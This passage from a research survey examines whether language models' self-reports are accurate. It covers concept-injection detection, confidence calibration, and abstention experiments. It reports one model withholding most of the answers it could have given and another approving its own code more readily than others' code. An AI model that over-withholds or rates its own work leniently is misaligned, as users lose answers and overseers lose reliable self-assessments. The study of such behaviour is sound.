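where *v* is the concept's vector scaled to length 1. The injection strength *α* is then relative to the size of the original activation, so at a strength of 3 the added vector is three times as long as the activation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, add *αv* and leave each *v* at its original length, so the same *α* gives some concepts a bigger push than others. A strength of 2 in one paper is not comparable with a strength of 2 in the other.

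Relative strength becomes less informative as it grows. The models that Zou and colleagues tested rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the direction of the vector matters more than its length. If *v* is perpendicular to *h*, the cosine of the angle between the new activation and *v* is *α*/√(1 + *α*²), which is 0.71 at a strength of 1, 0.95 at 3 and 0.99 at 6. Raising the strength from 3 to 6 therefore doubles the nominal distance but barely changes the activation's direction.

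Strength also doesn't measure the vector's direction. Zou and colleagues found that models reported random vectors of the same length effectively no more often than they gave false alarms. Among vectors for real concepts, the ones models located well differed from the rest more in their alignment with the relevant parts of the network than in the size of the changes they caused.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa derive a measure that allows for direction. They suppose that activations at the injection point vary normally around an average *μ* over similar prompts, with covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. An injection shifts the average by *αv*. The best possible detector calculates the score

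*s* = *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)

which gives more weight to a shift in directions where activations normally vary little. The average score is 0 without an injection and *α*(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*) with one, and its variance is *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v* either way. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

*α*√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

The d′ of the ideal detector is the length of the added vector divided by the standard deviation of activations in that vector's direction. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, adding a vector of length 2 gives a d′ of 0.2 in the noisy direction and 2 in the quiet one. An unbiased ideal detector would be right 54 per cent of the time in the first case and 84 per cent in the second.

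A language model need not be anything like the ideal detector, however. A random vector usually has some component in the quiet directions, and these dominate *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*, so the formula will tend to rate random vectors as easy to detect. Zou and colleagues' models hardly ever located them. If a detector instead weights the activations by some other vector *t*, its d′ is

*α*(*t*ᵀ*v*) / √(*t*ᵀΣ*t*)

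which is zero whenever *v* is perpendicular to *t*, however strong the injection. This looks like the better measure of distance, but somebody has to find *t* without using the reports that they want to test. Estimating Σ is demanding too. A covariance matrix calculated from sampled activations has no inverse unless there are more prompts than coordinates, and a large model has thousands of coordinates.

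### Task length and measured difficulty

For forecasts of success, the experimenter can measure the task instead of the model. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) fits a boundary at the length where accuracy on a task that requires an exact count drops from above one half to significantly below it. Lucky guesses could create a false boundary, so the paper calculates how likely that is. A model that guesses among four values centred on the right one succeeds a quarter of the time at each length. The chance that it succeeds at half or more of *k* lengths is at most exp(−0.1438*k*), which is below one in a thousand when *k* is 49. But models that have lost count tend to give one of a few round numbers, so they could be right by accident when the true count is round.

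Measured difficulty only approximates what the model finds hard. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B which of two cities had more people, it was right 61.8 per cent of the time, and the ratio of the populations only weakly predicted its individual choices. They suggest that what the model recalls about a city varies for reasons unrelated to the city's size. In another task, they blurred pictures to make the task harder. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the amount of blur gives a scale of difficulty, but the right answer doesn't change at any point on that scale.

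The length of a task is also visible in the prompt, so a model could guess that it will fail at an extremely long task without any access to its own abilities. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) provides a suitable control. It asked models to judge the temperature at which they had generated a sentence, and gave the same prompt and sentence to other models. Similarly, if a second model shown the same task predicts the first model's success as well as the first model does, the predictions don't require self-knowledge.

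### When the measure and the report share a signal

If the experimenter measures distance using the same signal that produced the report, errors will cluster near zero distance even if no state is near the boundary. The noisy reporter described earlier says yes when its reading *r* is above the boundary *c*. Suppose that every state is exactly one *σ* (the standard deviation of the noise) from the boundary, with half on each side. A plot of error rate against true distance would then be a single point, at one *σ* and 16 per cent.

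Now suppose the experimenter uses |*r* − *c*| as the distance. The chance that a report is wrong, given its reading, is 1/(1 + exp(2|*r* − *c*|/*σ*)). This is 50 per cent when the reading is at the boundary, 12 per cent when it is one *σ* away and 2 per cent when it is two *σ* away. The plot has the shape the margin principle predicts, even though none of the states is borderline.

An and colleagues sorted questions into ten groups by distance from the probe's plane and found that the probe's accuracy rose with distance. Its AUROC was below 0.6 in the nearest group. A working probe should behave this way. The result supports their decision to fine-tune models on cases far from the plane, but it isn't evidence about where the models' self-reports go wrong.

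The measure and the report will be somewhat related, since a grounded report depends on the state that the experimenter is measuring. But their noise must be separate, so that the noise that pushes a report onto the wrong side of the boundary doesn't also shift the measurement.

| Measure of distance | Reports it can test | Where it becomes circular |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | Claims to know, or stated confidence, from a separate conversation | Confidence calculated from agreement among the same samples |
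| Logit difference between two answers | Stated confidence or abstention, ideally under another wording | The answer itself, or a probability calculated from the same logits |
| Distance from a probe's plane, read before the self-report question | Claims to know, or stated confidence | The probe's own verdicts, or a probe trained on the model's self-reports |
| Relative injection strength | Whether and where an injection happened | Strengths or concepts chosen because the model reported them well |
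| Signal-to-noise ratio, with Σ from ordinary prompts | Whether an injection happened | A detector direction fitted to the model's reports |
| Task length or measured difficulty | Forecasts made before the attempt | Difficulty ratings that come from the model itself |

Even when distance is measured by injection strength, which the experimenter controls, the models' reports can still influence the result. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which each model located injections best, and kept the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy. This selection made sense for finding the mechanism, and they say that their results apply to this screened pool. But an error-distance curve for those concepts would overstate how well the models locate injections.

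Lindsey describes a different leak, in which the injected concept directly affects the model's wording. Suppose an experimenter stimulates neurons that make a model more likely to say "love", and the model answers that it is thinking about love. The answer is accurate, but the model may have given it only because the stimulation made that word more likely. Asking whether or where an injection happened is therefore a cleaner test than asking which concept was injected.

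### Label noise that looks like clustering

Repeated sampling can make a model's perfectly accurate reports look unreliable near the boundary. For example, a model might claim to know an answer if and only if its true success rate is above one half. The experimenter can't observe that rate, so they sample ten answers and label the question "known" if more than five are right and "unknown" if fewer than five are.

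| True success rate | Label on the wrong side, 10 samples | Tie, 10 samples | Label on the wrong side, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 26% | 23% | 13% |
| 60% | 17% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 4.7% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 2.6% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | under 0.02% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

All of this model's claims are true, yet it appears to be wrong on about a quarter of the questions at 55 per cent and almost none of those at 90 per cent. If the experimenter treats ties as "unknown", the apparent error rate at 55 per cent rises to about half. Label noise also makes a flat error curve look sloped. Suppose a model's reports are wrong 10 per cent of the time at every distance, and the experimenter discards ties. The apparent error rate is then 37 per cent for questions at 55 per cent and 10 per cent for questions at 90 per cent.

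Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and required more than half to be correct. Under this rule, a question with a true success rate of 55 per cent fails 52 per cent of the time. Their overall results are still stable because the noise averages out over about two thousand facts. Resampling the answers moved the share of facts above the threshold by no more than about half a percentage point either way. This averaging does not help a test of self-reports, which compares each report with the label of one particular fact.

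More samples help, but slowly for the cases closest to the boundary. The experimenter can also replace the hard label with a probability, using the Bayesian approach of *Don't Pass@k* (2025). If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, six right answers out of ten leave a 27 per cent chance that the true rate is below one half. A claim to know that answer can then be counted as 27 per cent likely to be wrong.

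Discarding ambiguous questions is less useful here. One training method that An and colleagues compare with their own keeps only questions on which all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong. This would keep 35 per cent of questions with a true success rate of 90 per cent but only 0.3 per cent of those at 55 per cent, which the margin principle is about. It would be better to simulate a perfect reporter with the same number of samples per question and count only the clustering that exceeds what the simulation produces.

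### What average accuracy hides

A model that scores 60 per cent on a benchmark might answer the same 60 per cent of the questions correctly on every run, so that no question is near the state boundary, or it might have a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, so that every question is near it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) shows a similar difference in a comparison of two models. Model A won on 41 of 80 prompts in a single run, but repeated runs showed that the two models were not evenly matched on every prompt. A had a more than 75 per cent chance of winning on 23 prompts, as did B on about 20, and neither won consistently on the rest.

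The average accuracy of self-reports similarly does not show the report boundary, which is the success rate above which a model claims to know the answer. Suppose 100 questions have true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the state boundary is 50 per cent, so the model counts as knowing an answer above that rate. A model that starts claiming knowledge at 30 per cent overclaims on about 20 questions. One that starts at 70 per cent denies knowing about 20 answers that it knows. Both are about 80 per cent accurate, as is a model whose reports are wrong at random on one question in five. Plotting the share of "I know this" reports against the true success rate distinguishes the three. The curve crosses one half at 30 per cent for the first model, 70 per cent for the second and 50 per cent for the third.

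## Confidence in answers as questions get harder

A model's judgement that its answer is right is an easy self-report to check, because an experimenter can mark the answer. Much of the work on such judgements goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True). P(True) tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It distinguished them better in larger models, and better still when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question.

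Kadavath and colleagues also tested calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives an 80 per cent probability are right. Their largest models were close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but were less well calibrated when "none of the above" replaced one option.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. For example, a model that gets 70 per cent of questions right and assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence never varies. To test the margin prediction, we need to know how confidence changes with a question's distance from the boundary where the right answer changes.

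### Evidence of known strength

Kumaran and colleagues controlled that distance in three visual tasks. In the first, the model had to choose the larger of two circles. In the second, it had to choose which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. In the third, it had to classify a square with rounded corners as more angular or more round. In each task, the experimenters could make the evidence as weak or strong as they liked.

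They analysed the results using statistical decision confidence, a theory from neuroscience that defines confidence as the probability that a choice is right, given the decision-maker's internal evidence. As in the noisy-threshold model, the decision-maker has only a noisy reading *r* of the strength of the evidence, *x*. The sign of *r* determines the choice, and its size determines the confidence.

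The noise for a language model comes from irrelevant features of the pictures. The researchers moved the circles, drew new random patterns for the contrast patches, and changed the size and position of the rounded squares, while keeping the evidence equally strong.

If a model's logit difference behaves like the reading *r*, four patterns should appear:

1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows.
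2. The logit difference rises steadily as the evidence shifts from one answer to the other.
3. Among pictures with equally strong evidence, answers with a larger lead are right more often.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the lead grows on right answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

Stronger evidence should make wrong answers less confident. An error occurs only when noise outweighs the evidence. If the evidence is strong, noise large enough to do this is rare, and much larger noise is rarer still, so most readings that cross the boundary end up only just past it, where confidence is low. If the evidence is weak, ordinary noise can carry a reading well past the boundary.

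For normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*, the average distance of the reading from the boundary is:

right answers: *x* + *σ*φ(*x*/*σ*)/Φ(*x*/*σ*)

wrong answers: *σ*φ(*x*/*σ*)/Φ(−*x*/*σ*) − *x*

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is as before.

| Strength of evidence | Share of wrong answers | Average distance when right | Average distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
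| 0 | 50% | 0.80*σ* | 0.80*σ* |
| 1*σ* | 16% | 1.29*σ* | 0.53*σ* |
| 2*σ* | 2.3% | 2.06*σ* | 0.37*σ* |
| 3*σ* | 0.1% | 3.00*σ* | 0.28*σ* |

Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four patterns in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the slope of the lead against the strength of the evidence was +8.08 on right answers and −1.11 on wrong ones. The difference in contrast never exceeded about 0.4, so the fitted lead grew by about 3.2 logits on right answers and shrank by about 0.4 on wrong ones from the weakest evidence to the strongest. In the circle task, the slopes were +7.21 on right answers and −3.70 on wrong ones. Among pairs of circles with similar evidence, each extra logit of lead multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.3.

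The patterns also appeared when Qwen had to recall facts. When it judged which of two cities had more people, each doubling of the population ratio raised its lead by 0.30 logits on right answers and lowered it by 0.15 on wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results on the visual tasks they took, except that Gemma 3's lead on wrong answers stayed flat in the contrast task instead of falling. Gemini Flash 3 reasons in writing before it answers, so Kumaran and colleagues cut off its reasoning at 90 per cent of its length and read the logits there. They left out Gemma 4's results on the circle task, where a strong bias towards one answer kept its accuracy at 51 per cent.

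The shape task is a weaker test than the other two because it has no objective boundary. The researchers put the boundary where each model switched from "angular" to "round", which was 73 per cent of the way from square to circle for Qwen and 38 per cent for Gemma 3. A shape halfway along therefore counts as angular for Qwen and round for Gemma. An "error" in this task is an answer that differs from the model's own usual answer, so the task could not have revealed a displaced boundary.

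These findings are about logits, and the models did not state their confidence. The results show that the kind of signal a good confidence report would need is available when the model answers, but not that the model uses it when someone asks how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues cite other work in which stated confidence and answer logits diverged and influenced behaviour separately.

The four patterns also do not show that the lead represents a probability. It could represent the raw strength of the evidence, without accounting for its reliability. In that case, the same lead would mean a lower chance of being right on poor pictures than on good ones. Telling these possibilities apart would require varying the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength, which these tasks did not do.

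### Withholding answers

A follow-up to the contrast task comes closer to a self-report. Qwen received the picture and its own answer again and had to either give that answer to the user or abstain. Its instructions were to abstain, "although this will disappoint the user", unless it thought the answer had a 60 per cent chance of being right.

Qwen withheld 87.7 per cent of its answers. The ones it gave were 99.95 per cent accurate, compared with 92.2 per cent for all its answers. The size of the lead was a better predictor of which answers it withheld (AUROC 0.840) than the strength of the evidence (0.796). Kumaran and colleagues call this abstention near-optimal, because a rule that withheld the answers with the smallest leads would have raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by only 0.05 percentage points. Qwen's decisions matched that rule on 91.6 per cent of trials, compared with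 about 78 per cent expected if both had withheld 87.7 per cent of answers at random.

Qwen chose well which answers to keep, but it withheld far too many. The answers it withheld were right 91.2 per cent of the time. For the average to be that high, at most 22 per cent of them could have had less than a 60 per cent chance of being right. If we read each abstention as a claim that the answer's chance of being right was below 60 per cent, at least 78 per cent of those claims were false.

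Here the boundary is displaced but sensitivity is good. The number in the prompt doesn't seem to have worked as a probability at all. The researchers chose 60 per cent after finding that more permissive prompts made Qwen give almost every answer and stricter ones made it withhold almost every answer. An overseer using such a model would have to find the right wording by trial and error, and could not assume that the model would use "60 per cent" as they intended.

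### Complex scenes

The full pattern disappeared when the questions required several steps of visual reasoning. The experimenters showed Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, blurred by varying amounts, and asked questions such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects. The lead still helped predict accuracy, and adding it to the amount of blur as a predictor raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by 0.029 to 0.072.

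For correct answers, the lead grew as the pictures became sharper, with slopes from +0.35 to +1.22 per standard deviation of sharpness. For wrong answers, the slopes ran from −0.09 to +0.14, so the lead was roughly the same whether the picture was sharp or blurred. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the theory. The theory makes no firm prediction here, because blur favours neither answer and so nobody knows how it should change the model's internal evidence.

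That is fair, but the result still counts against the idea that errors on easy questions will come with low confidence. This may be because mistakes about sharp pictures come from something other than noise, such as counting the wrong group of objects. The model could then have clear evidence for the answer to the wrong question. Qwen had a strong bias towards saying yes in these tasks, so the researchers analysed only the questions whose right answer was yes.

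### What models say about their confidence

Stated confidence has done much worse than logits. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models wrote two solutions to each problem, picked the better one and stated their confidence in that choice from 0 to 100. Three other language models judged which solution was better, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the majority.

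Across 17,420 choices, average stated confidence was only 0.005 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the choice was correct than when it was wrong. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, the model was more confident on average when it was wrong. When Woo and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all three judges agreed, the difference in average confidence was still 0.008, and 38 per cent of the choices made with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong.

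Many of these pairs may have been close to ties. OpenThinker2-7B solved 94.7 per cent of the problems in one of the mathematics sets, so most of its pairs there probably contained two correct solutions, and the judges had to choose between them on presentation. Unanimity does not remove this problem, because three judges who each chose at random would agree a quarter of the time. If most of the pairs were near-ties, the margin principle predicts frequent wrong choices.

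Near-ties cannot explain the high confidence, however, because a model that could detect how close two solutions were would report confidence near 50 per cent. JiuZhang3.0-7B did so in about 54 per cent of its choices, and 49 per cent of those were right. In another 44 per cent of its choices it reported about 98.5 per cent confidence, but only 58 per cent of those were right. Its reports were slightly informative, but accuracy rose by only 9 points when confidence rose by nearly 50, which is close to what we would expect if access were missing.

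All of these models are small or old by current standards. The most capable are Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model read three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hesitant.

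Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). For the other five models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. With no extra context in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence (64 per cent) was close to its accuracy (63 per cent), but across the matching experiments its confidence had no detectable relation to which of its answers were right.

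DeepSeek V4 attributed the seventeen-year-old's text to an adult in 90 per cent of trials without extra context, and its confidence averaged 88 per cent across all its matches. Lee argues that the models took a formal style as a sign of age. If so, the models may have a displaced boundary between teenage and adult writing, set at too low a level of formality. But three texts are far too few to locate such a boundary, and the correlations mostly reflect repeated runs on those texts.

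### Judging one's own code

A result from programming could be read as direct support for clustering. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 whether programs written for contest problems at six levels of difficulty were correct. When the model judged its own programs, its accuracy was high on easy problems, fell at intermediate difficulty and rose again on the hardest ones. This recovery was weaker in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. When the programs were written by people, accuracy fell steadily with difficulty.

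The recovery could come from a judge that used only the difficulty of each problem, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the model can recognise its own mistakes. Suppose a model's programs are right 95 per cent of the time on easy problems, 50 per cent on intermediate ones and 5 per cent on the hardest. A judge that approved every program for an easy problem and rejected every program for one of the hardest, without reading any of them, would be right 95 per cent of the time on both groups and 50 per cent of the time on intermediate problems. A forecast made before the model attempted the problem could be equally accurate.

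Other results in the same study fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy also dipped and recovered when it judged programs by other models, so the shape does not depend on self-knowledge. When it judged programs by weaker models, which could not solve the hard problems, most of its correct judgements on those problems were rejections. Its accuracy did not recover on human code. That would fit the explanation if many of the human solutions to hard problems were right, though differences in style could also explain it. Settling the matter would require measuring sensitivity separately at each level of difficulty.

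DeepSeek-V3 also approved its own programs more readily than programs written by QwQ-32B. This suggests that its criterion depends on whose work it is judging, which would lead it to overclaim even where its sensitivity is good.

### Errors made with certainty

Errors that a language model makes firmly and repeatedly are the hardest for the noisy-threshold model to explain. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's top-scoring response and all 15 random samples gave essentially the same wrong answer. A model that gave that answer less than about 82 per cent of the time would produce 15 matching samples less than 5 per cent of the time. The model's success rate on such a question is therefore probably below 18 per cent, at least 32 points from a state boundary at one half.

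Models' judgements of their own answers were less reliable for consistent errors, which were repeated across samples, than for errors that varied. Tan and colleagues measured these judgements using P(True) for four models on two sets of questions. The AUROC for separating errors from right answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 for consistent errors and from 0.67 to 0.85 for varied ones, and it was lower for consistent errors in all eight comparisons. A method that measures disagreement among samples did no better than chance on consistent errors, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected those errors for showing no disagreement.

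Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain most of these cases, because a mistake in the key would tend to make every capable model appear wrong in the same way. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with different instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. The models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 14 per cent of the questions they had known. Under ordinary-sounding prompts, they were highly certain in between 9 and 43 per cent of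 these errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

These high-certainty errors recurred across prompt types more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompt types on one set of questions, measuring certainty by the probability of the answer's first token. The sets of high-certainty errors overlapped by 26 to 41 per cent, compared with 5 to 14 per cent for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

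The study also shows how repeated sampling can overstate a model's margin. The model gave a mix of right and wrong answers across the six attempts on fewer than 6 per cent of questions, so few looked borderline. A question with a true success rate of 55 per cent would produce such a mix about 95 per cent of the time, so six attempts were enough to find most of the borderline cases under one prompt. Yet when the instructions changed, the model gave wrong answers to some questions it had previously answered correctly all six times. If safety is understood to count rewordings as close cases, the model was nearer the boundary of knowledge on these questions than its six right answers suggested.

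Whether such errors refute clustering depends on how one measures distance. If distance means the lead of one answer over the others, clustering still holds in a weaker form. Simhi and colleagues found that right answers were more certain than wrong ones overall, so a larger lead still makes an error less likely, but the error rate does not approach zero, contrary to the noisy-threshold model's prediction. If distance means how far the success rate is from one half, consistent errors clearly contradict the idea that reports are safe far from the boundary. They occur at almost the greatest possible distance, and models have particular difficulty telling them from right answers.

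A displaced boundary does not explain them well either. It would produce errors over a limited range of difficulty and accurate reports beyond it, but a success rate near zero is already close to the end of the range. A better explanation is that the model's confidence depends on how strongly it favours an answer, and it can strongly favour a false one, perhaps because a misconception was common in its training data. In those cases it has access to the strength of its preference but not to whether the answer is true. A success rate near zero can therefore come from a model that guesses differently each time, which gives it a signal that its answers are unreliable, or from one that always gives the same wrong answer and has no such signal.

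Larger models may have this problem too. Tan and colleagues compared models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend holds for current models, a growing share of their remaining mistakes will be hard to detect from their own confidence.

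## How injection strength affects the detection of implanted concepts

Researchers can control distance from the boundary more easily for injected concepts than for confidence, because they choose the injection strength. If errors cluster around a strength of zero, a model should often miss weak injections and rarely miss strong ones.

### From a word to a graded answer

To make each concept vector, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a single word and recorded its activations at the last token before its reply. Subtracting the average activations for 100 other words removed what all such requests have in common, leaving a vector that mostly represents the word itself. The main experiments used 50 words, including "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes".

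The test is a short conversation in which the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model replies "Ok." The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Lindsey multiplied the vector by 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it at one layer, from just before this question until the end of the answer. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength.

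Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought and name the right concept. The claim also had to come no later than the first mention of the concept, so that a model could not infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. With only 50 trials, a 20 per cent result is compatible with a true rate of 11 to 33 per cent, and choosing the best combination after seeing the results tends to overstate the rate. But the score counts only answers that name the concept, so the models may have noticed more injections than it suggests.

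The production models' lack of false positives in control trials seems to depend on training. Some variants that Anthropic trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false positives. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, gave so many that none had more successes than false positives.

The criterion also depends on the question. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injections, and it said yes 20 per cent of the time with no injection and 42 per cent with one. That is a d′ of only about 0.6. Just 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested any awareness of the concept.

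### Too weak and too strong

At low strengths the models usually denied that there was an injection, as the margin prediction implies. At high strengths they often stopped answering the question. With "dust" injected, Opus 4.1 described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At the highest strengths its output was often garbled.

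A single boundary cannot explain failures at both low and high strengths, because in the noisy-threshold model the chance of a yes only rises with strength. The condition still holds at high strengths, since the concept is still being injected. Reports fail there because the vector is added to the same activations that produce the answer. In the story of the warming morning, by contrast, the temperature changes what the woman feels but not her ability to think about it.

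If noticing an injection and answering coherently are independent, then, leaving aside whether the model names the right concept:

P(success) = P(notices) × P(answers coherently)

Suppose that between strengths 2 and 4 the chance of noticing rises from 30 to 90 per cent, while the chance of a coherent answer falls from 90 to 30 per cent. Success is then 27 per cent at both strengths, even though the chance of noticing has tripled. The tie between strengths 2 and 4 in Lindsey's results could hide such a difference. To test the margin prediction, we need to measure the chance of noticing separately.

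Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found a similar window of strengths in Gemma-3-27B, a model that accepts images. They showed it a blank grey picture and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought and what that thought was. They measured strength relative to the size of the original activation. Gemma missed most injections at a strength of 0.1 and did best at 0.2, where it detected 45 per cent of 150 concepts and correctly reported 35 per cent as thoughts. It gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. At strengths of 0.4 and above, its answers often did not follow the required format.

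Some failures at high strength were coherent but false. At a strength of 0.1, Gemma never reported the injected concept as something in the picture, but it did so on 23 per cent of trials at 0.2 and 51 per cent at 0.4. These errors became more common further from the boundary instead of clustering near it, although they were about where the concept came from, not whether it was present.

Strength is also a poor measure of distance when concepts differ. Lindsey found that some concepts went undetected at strengths that were sufficient for others. Repeated trials by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that such differences can be large. Gemma gave five answers for each of the 150 concepts at the same strength, and 32 per cent were successes. If all concepts had been equally easy, Gemma should have succeeded at least once on about 128 of them. If it had always succeeded on some concepts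 and always failed on the rest, the number would have been 48. The actual number was 70, so most of the variation came from differences between concepts rather than from chance. An average over many concepts could therefore rise gradually with strength even if each concept had its own sharp threshold.

The clearest example of a single boundary is a model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned to detect injections. It detected almost none below a strength of 1 and more than 90 per cent by a strength of 2.

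### When every answer moves towards yes

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Claude Opus. They added the vector only to the tokens of one sentence in the prompt, to keep the injection away from the answer. They then asked Llama whether it had detected an injected thought at that sentence, and recorded the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO".

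Without an injection, this difference averaged −3.96, which strongly favoured "no". An injection of strength 5 at the first layer raised the average by 3.19 to −0.77, which still favoured "no". But Hahami and colleagues counted an injection as detected if the difference rose above its baseline, and on this measure Llama was 97.3 per cent accurate.

They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The preference for yes rose by 3.22 logits, almost exactly as much as before. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 logits on average. The injections made Llama more inclined to say yes to anything, and its answers showed no further sign that it had detected them.

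At the first layer, the apparent error rate fell from about 40 per cent at strength 1 to 6 per cent at strength 2 and 3 per cent at strength 5. This error-distance curve has the shape that the margin principle predicts, but the control questions show that Llama had no detectable sensitivity to the injections. The error rate fell because stronger injections shifted Llama's response criterion further.

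Lindsey had used the same kind of control with Opus 4.1, asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the injections did not produce more yes answers. But questions about breathing underwater may be too easy a control, because they are so unlike the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried more similar questions on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With injections at many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. They take this as a sign that injections at those layers produce a bias towards yes specific to this kind of prompt.

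At other layers, the bias remained but did not fully account for detection. In one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injections in itself more often than it made either of these false claims. Neither Qwen nor Llama reported an injection in control trials, but with only 30 controls for Qwen and 50 for Llama, false positive rates of up to about 10 and 6 per cent remain possible.

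### Telling two strengths apart

A general shift towards answering yes cannot help a model choose between two sentences. Hahami and colleagues therefore injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out.

With injections at layer 3, Llama was right 83 per cent of the time for strengths 3 and 7, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did worse on strengths 3 and 5. Like people who stand near each other in Williamson's line, these are closer to the boundary, which in this task is the point where the two strengths are equal.

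If Llama compares two readings that each have independent noise of standard deviation *σ*, its accuracy should be

P(correct) = Φ((*α*₁ − *α*₂) / (√2 *σ*))

where *α*₁ is the greater strength and *α*₂ the lesser. An accuracy of 83 per cent for a difference of 4 implies 68 per cent for a difference of 2. But the formula also predicts equal accuracy for strengths 2 and 6, and Llama was right only 73 per cent of the time on that pair. Judging by ratios would not explain this, because 6 is three times 2 while 7 is less than two and a half times 3. The effect of an injection may grow faster than its strength, which would make the gap between 3 and 7 larger internally. The figures also rest on only ten concept vectors, so the discrepancy may be an accident of which concepts they used.

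Llama also located a single injection among ten sentences with up to 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It showed both abilities only for injections in early layers. For injections at layers 15 to 30, its comparisons of strength averaged 47 per cent accuracy. Claude did best with injections two thirds of the way through the model, so the two experiments may involve different abilities.

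These results are good evidence that Llama's answers depend on the size of an injection, but weaker evidence that Llama represents it as an injection. The injection may make a sentence stand out, and Llama may name whichever sentence stands out. Asking an unrelated question, such as which sentence is more interesting, would help test this. If Llama picked the injected sentence again, its answer to the original question would not be specifically about its internal state.

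Accuracy also depends on the layer and strengths chosen. A follow-up paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), compared six models, the largest of which judged about 95 per cent of strength comparisons correctly at its best layer and strengths. Before any special training, Llama 8B got every comparison right in its best setting, but averaged only about 44 per cent across all the layers and strength pairs in one sweep. Since the swaps cancel any preference for a position, an average below one half suggests that Llama tended to pick the weaker injection in some settings. The sweep included strengths as high as 50, which may disrupt the processing of a sentence so badly that a stronger injection no longer stands out more. A larger difference in strength is therefore not always easier to detect.

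### Noticing an injection without identifying it

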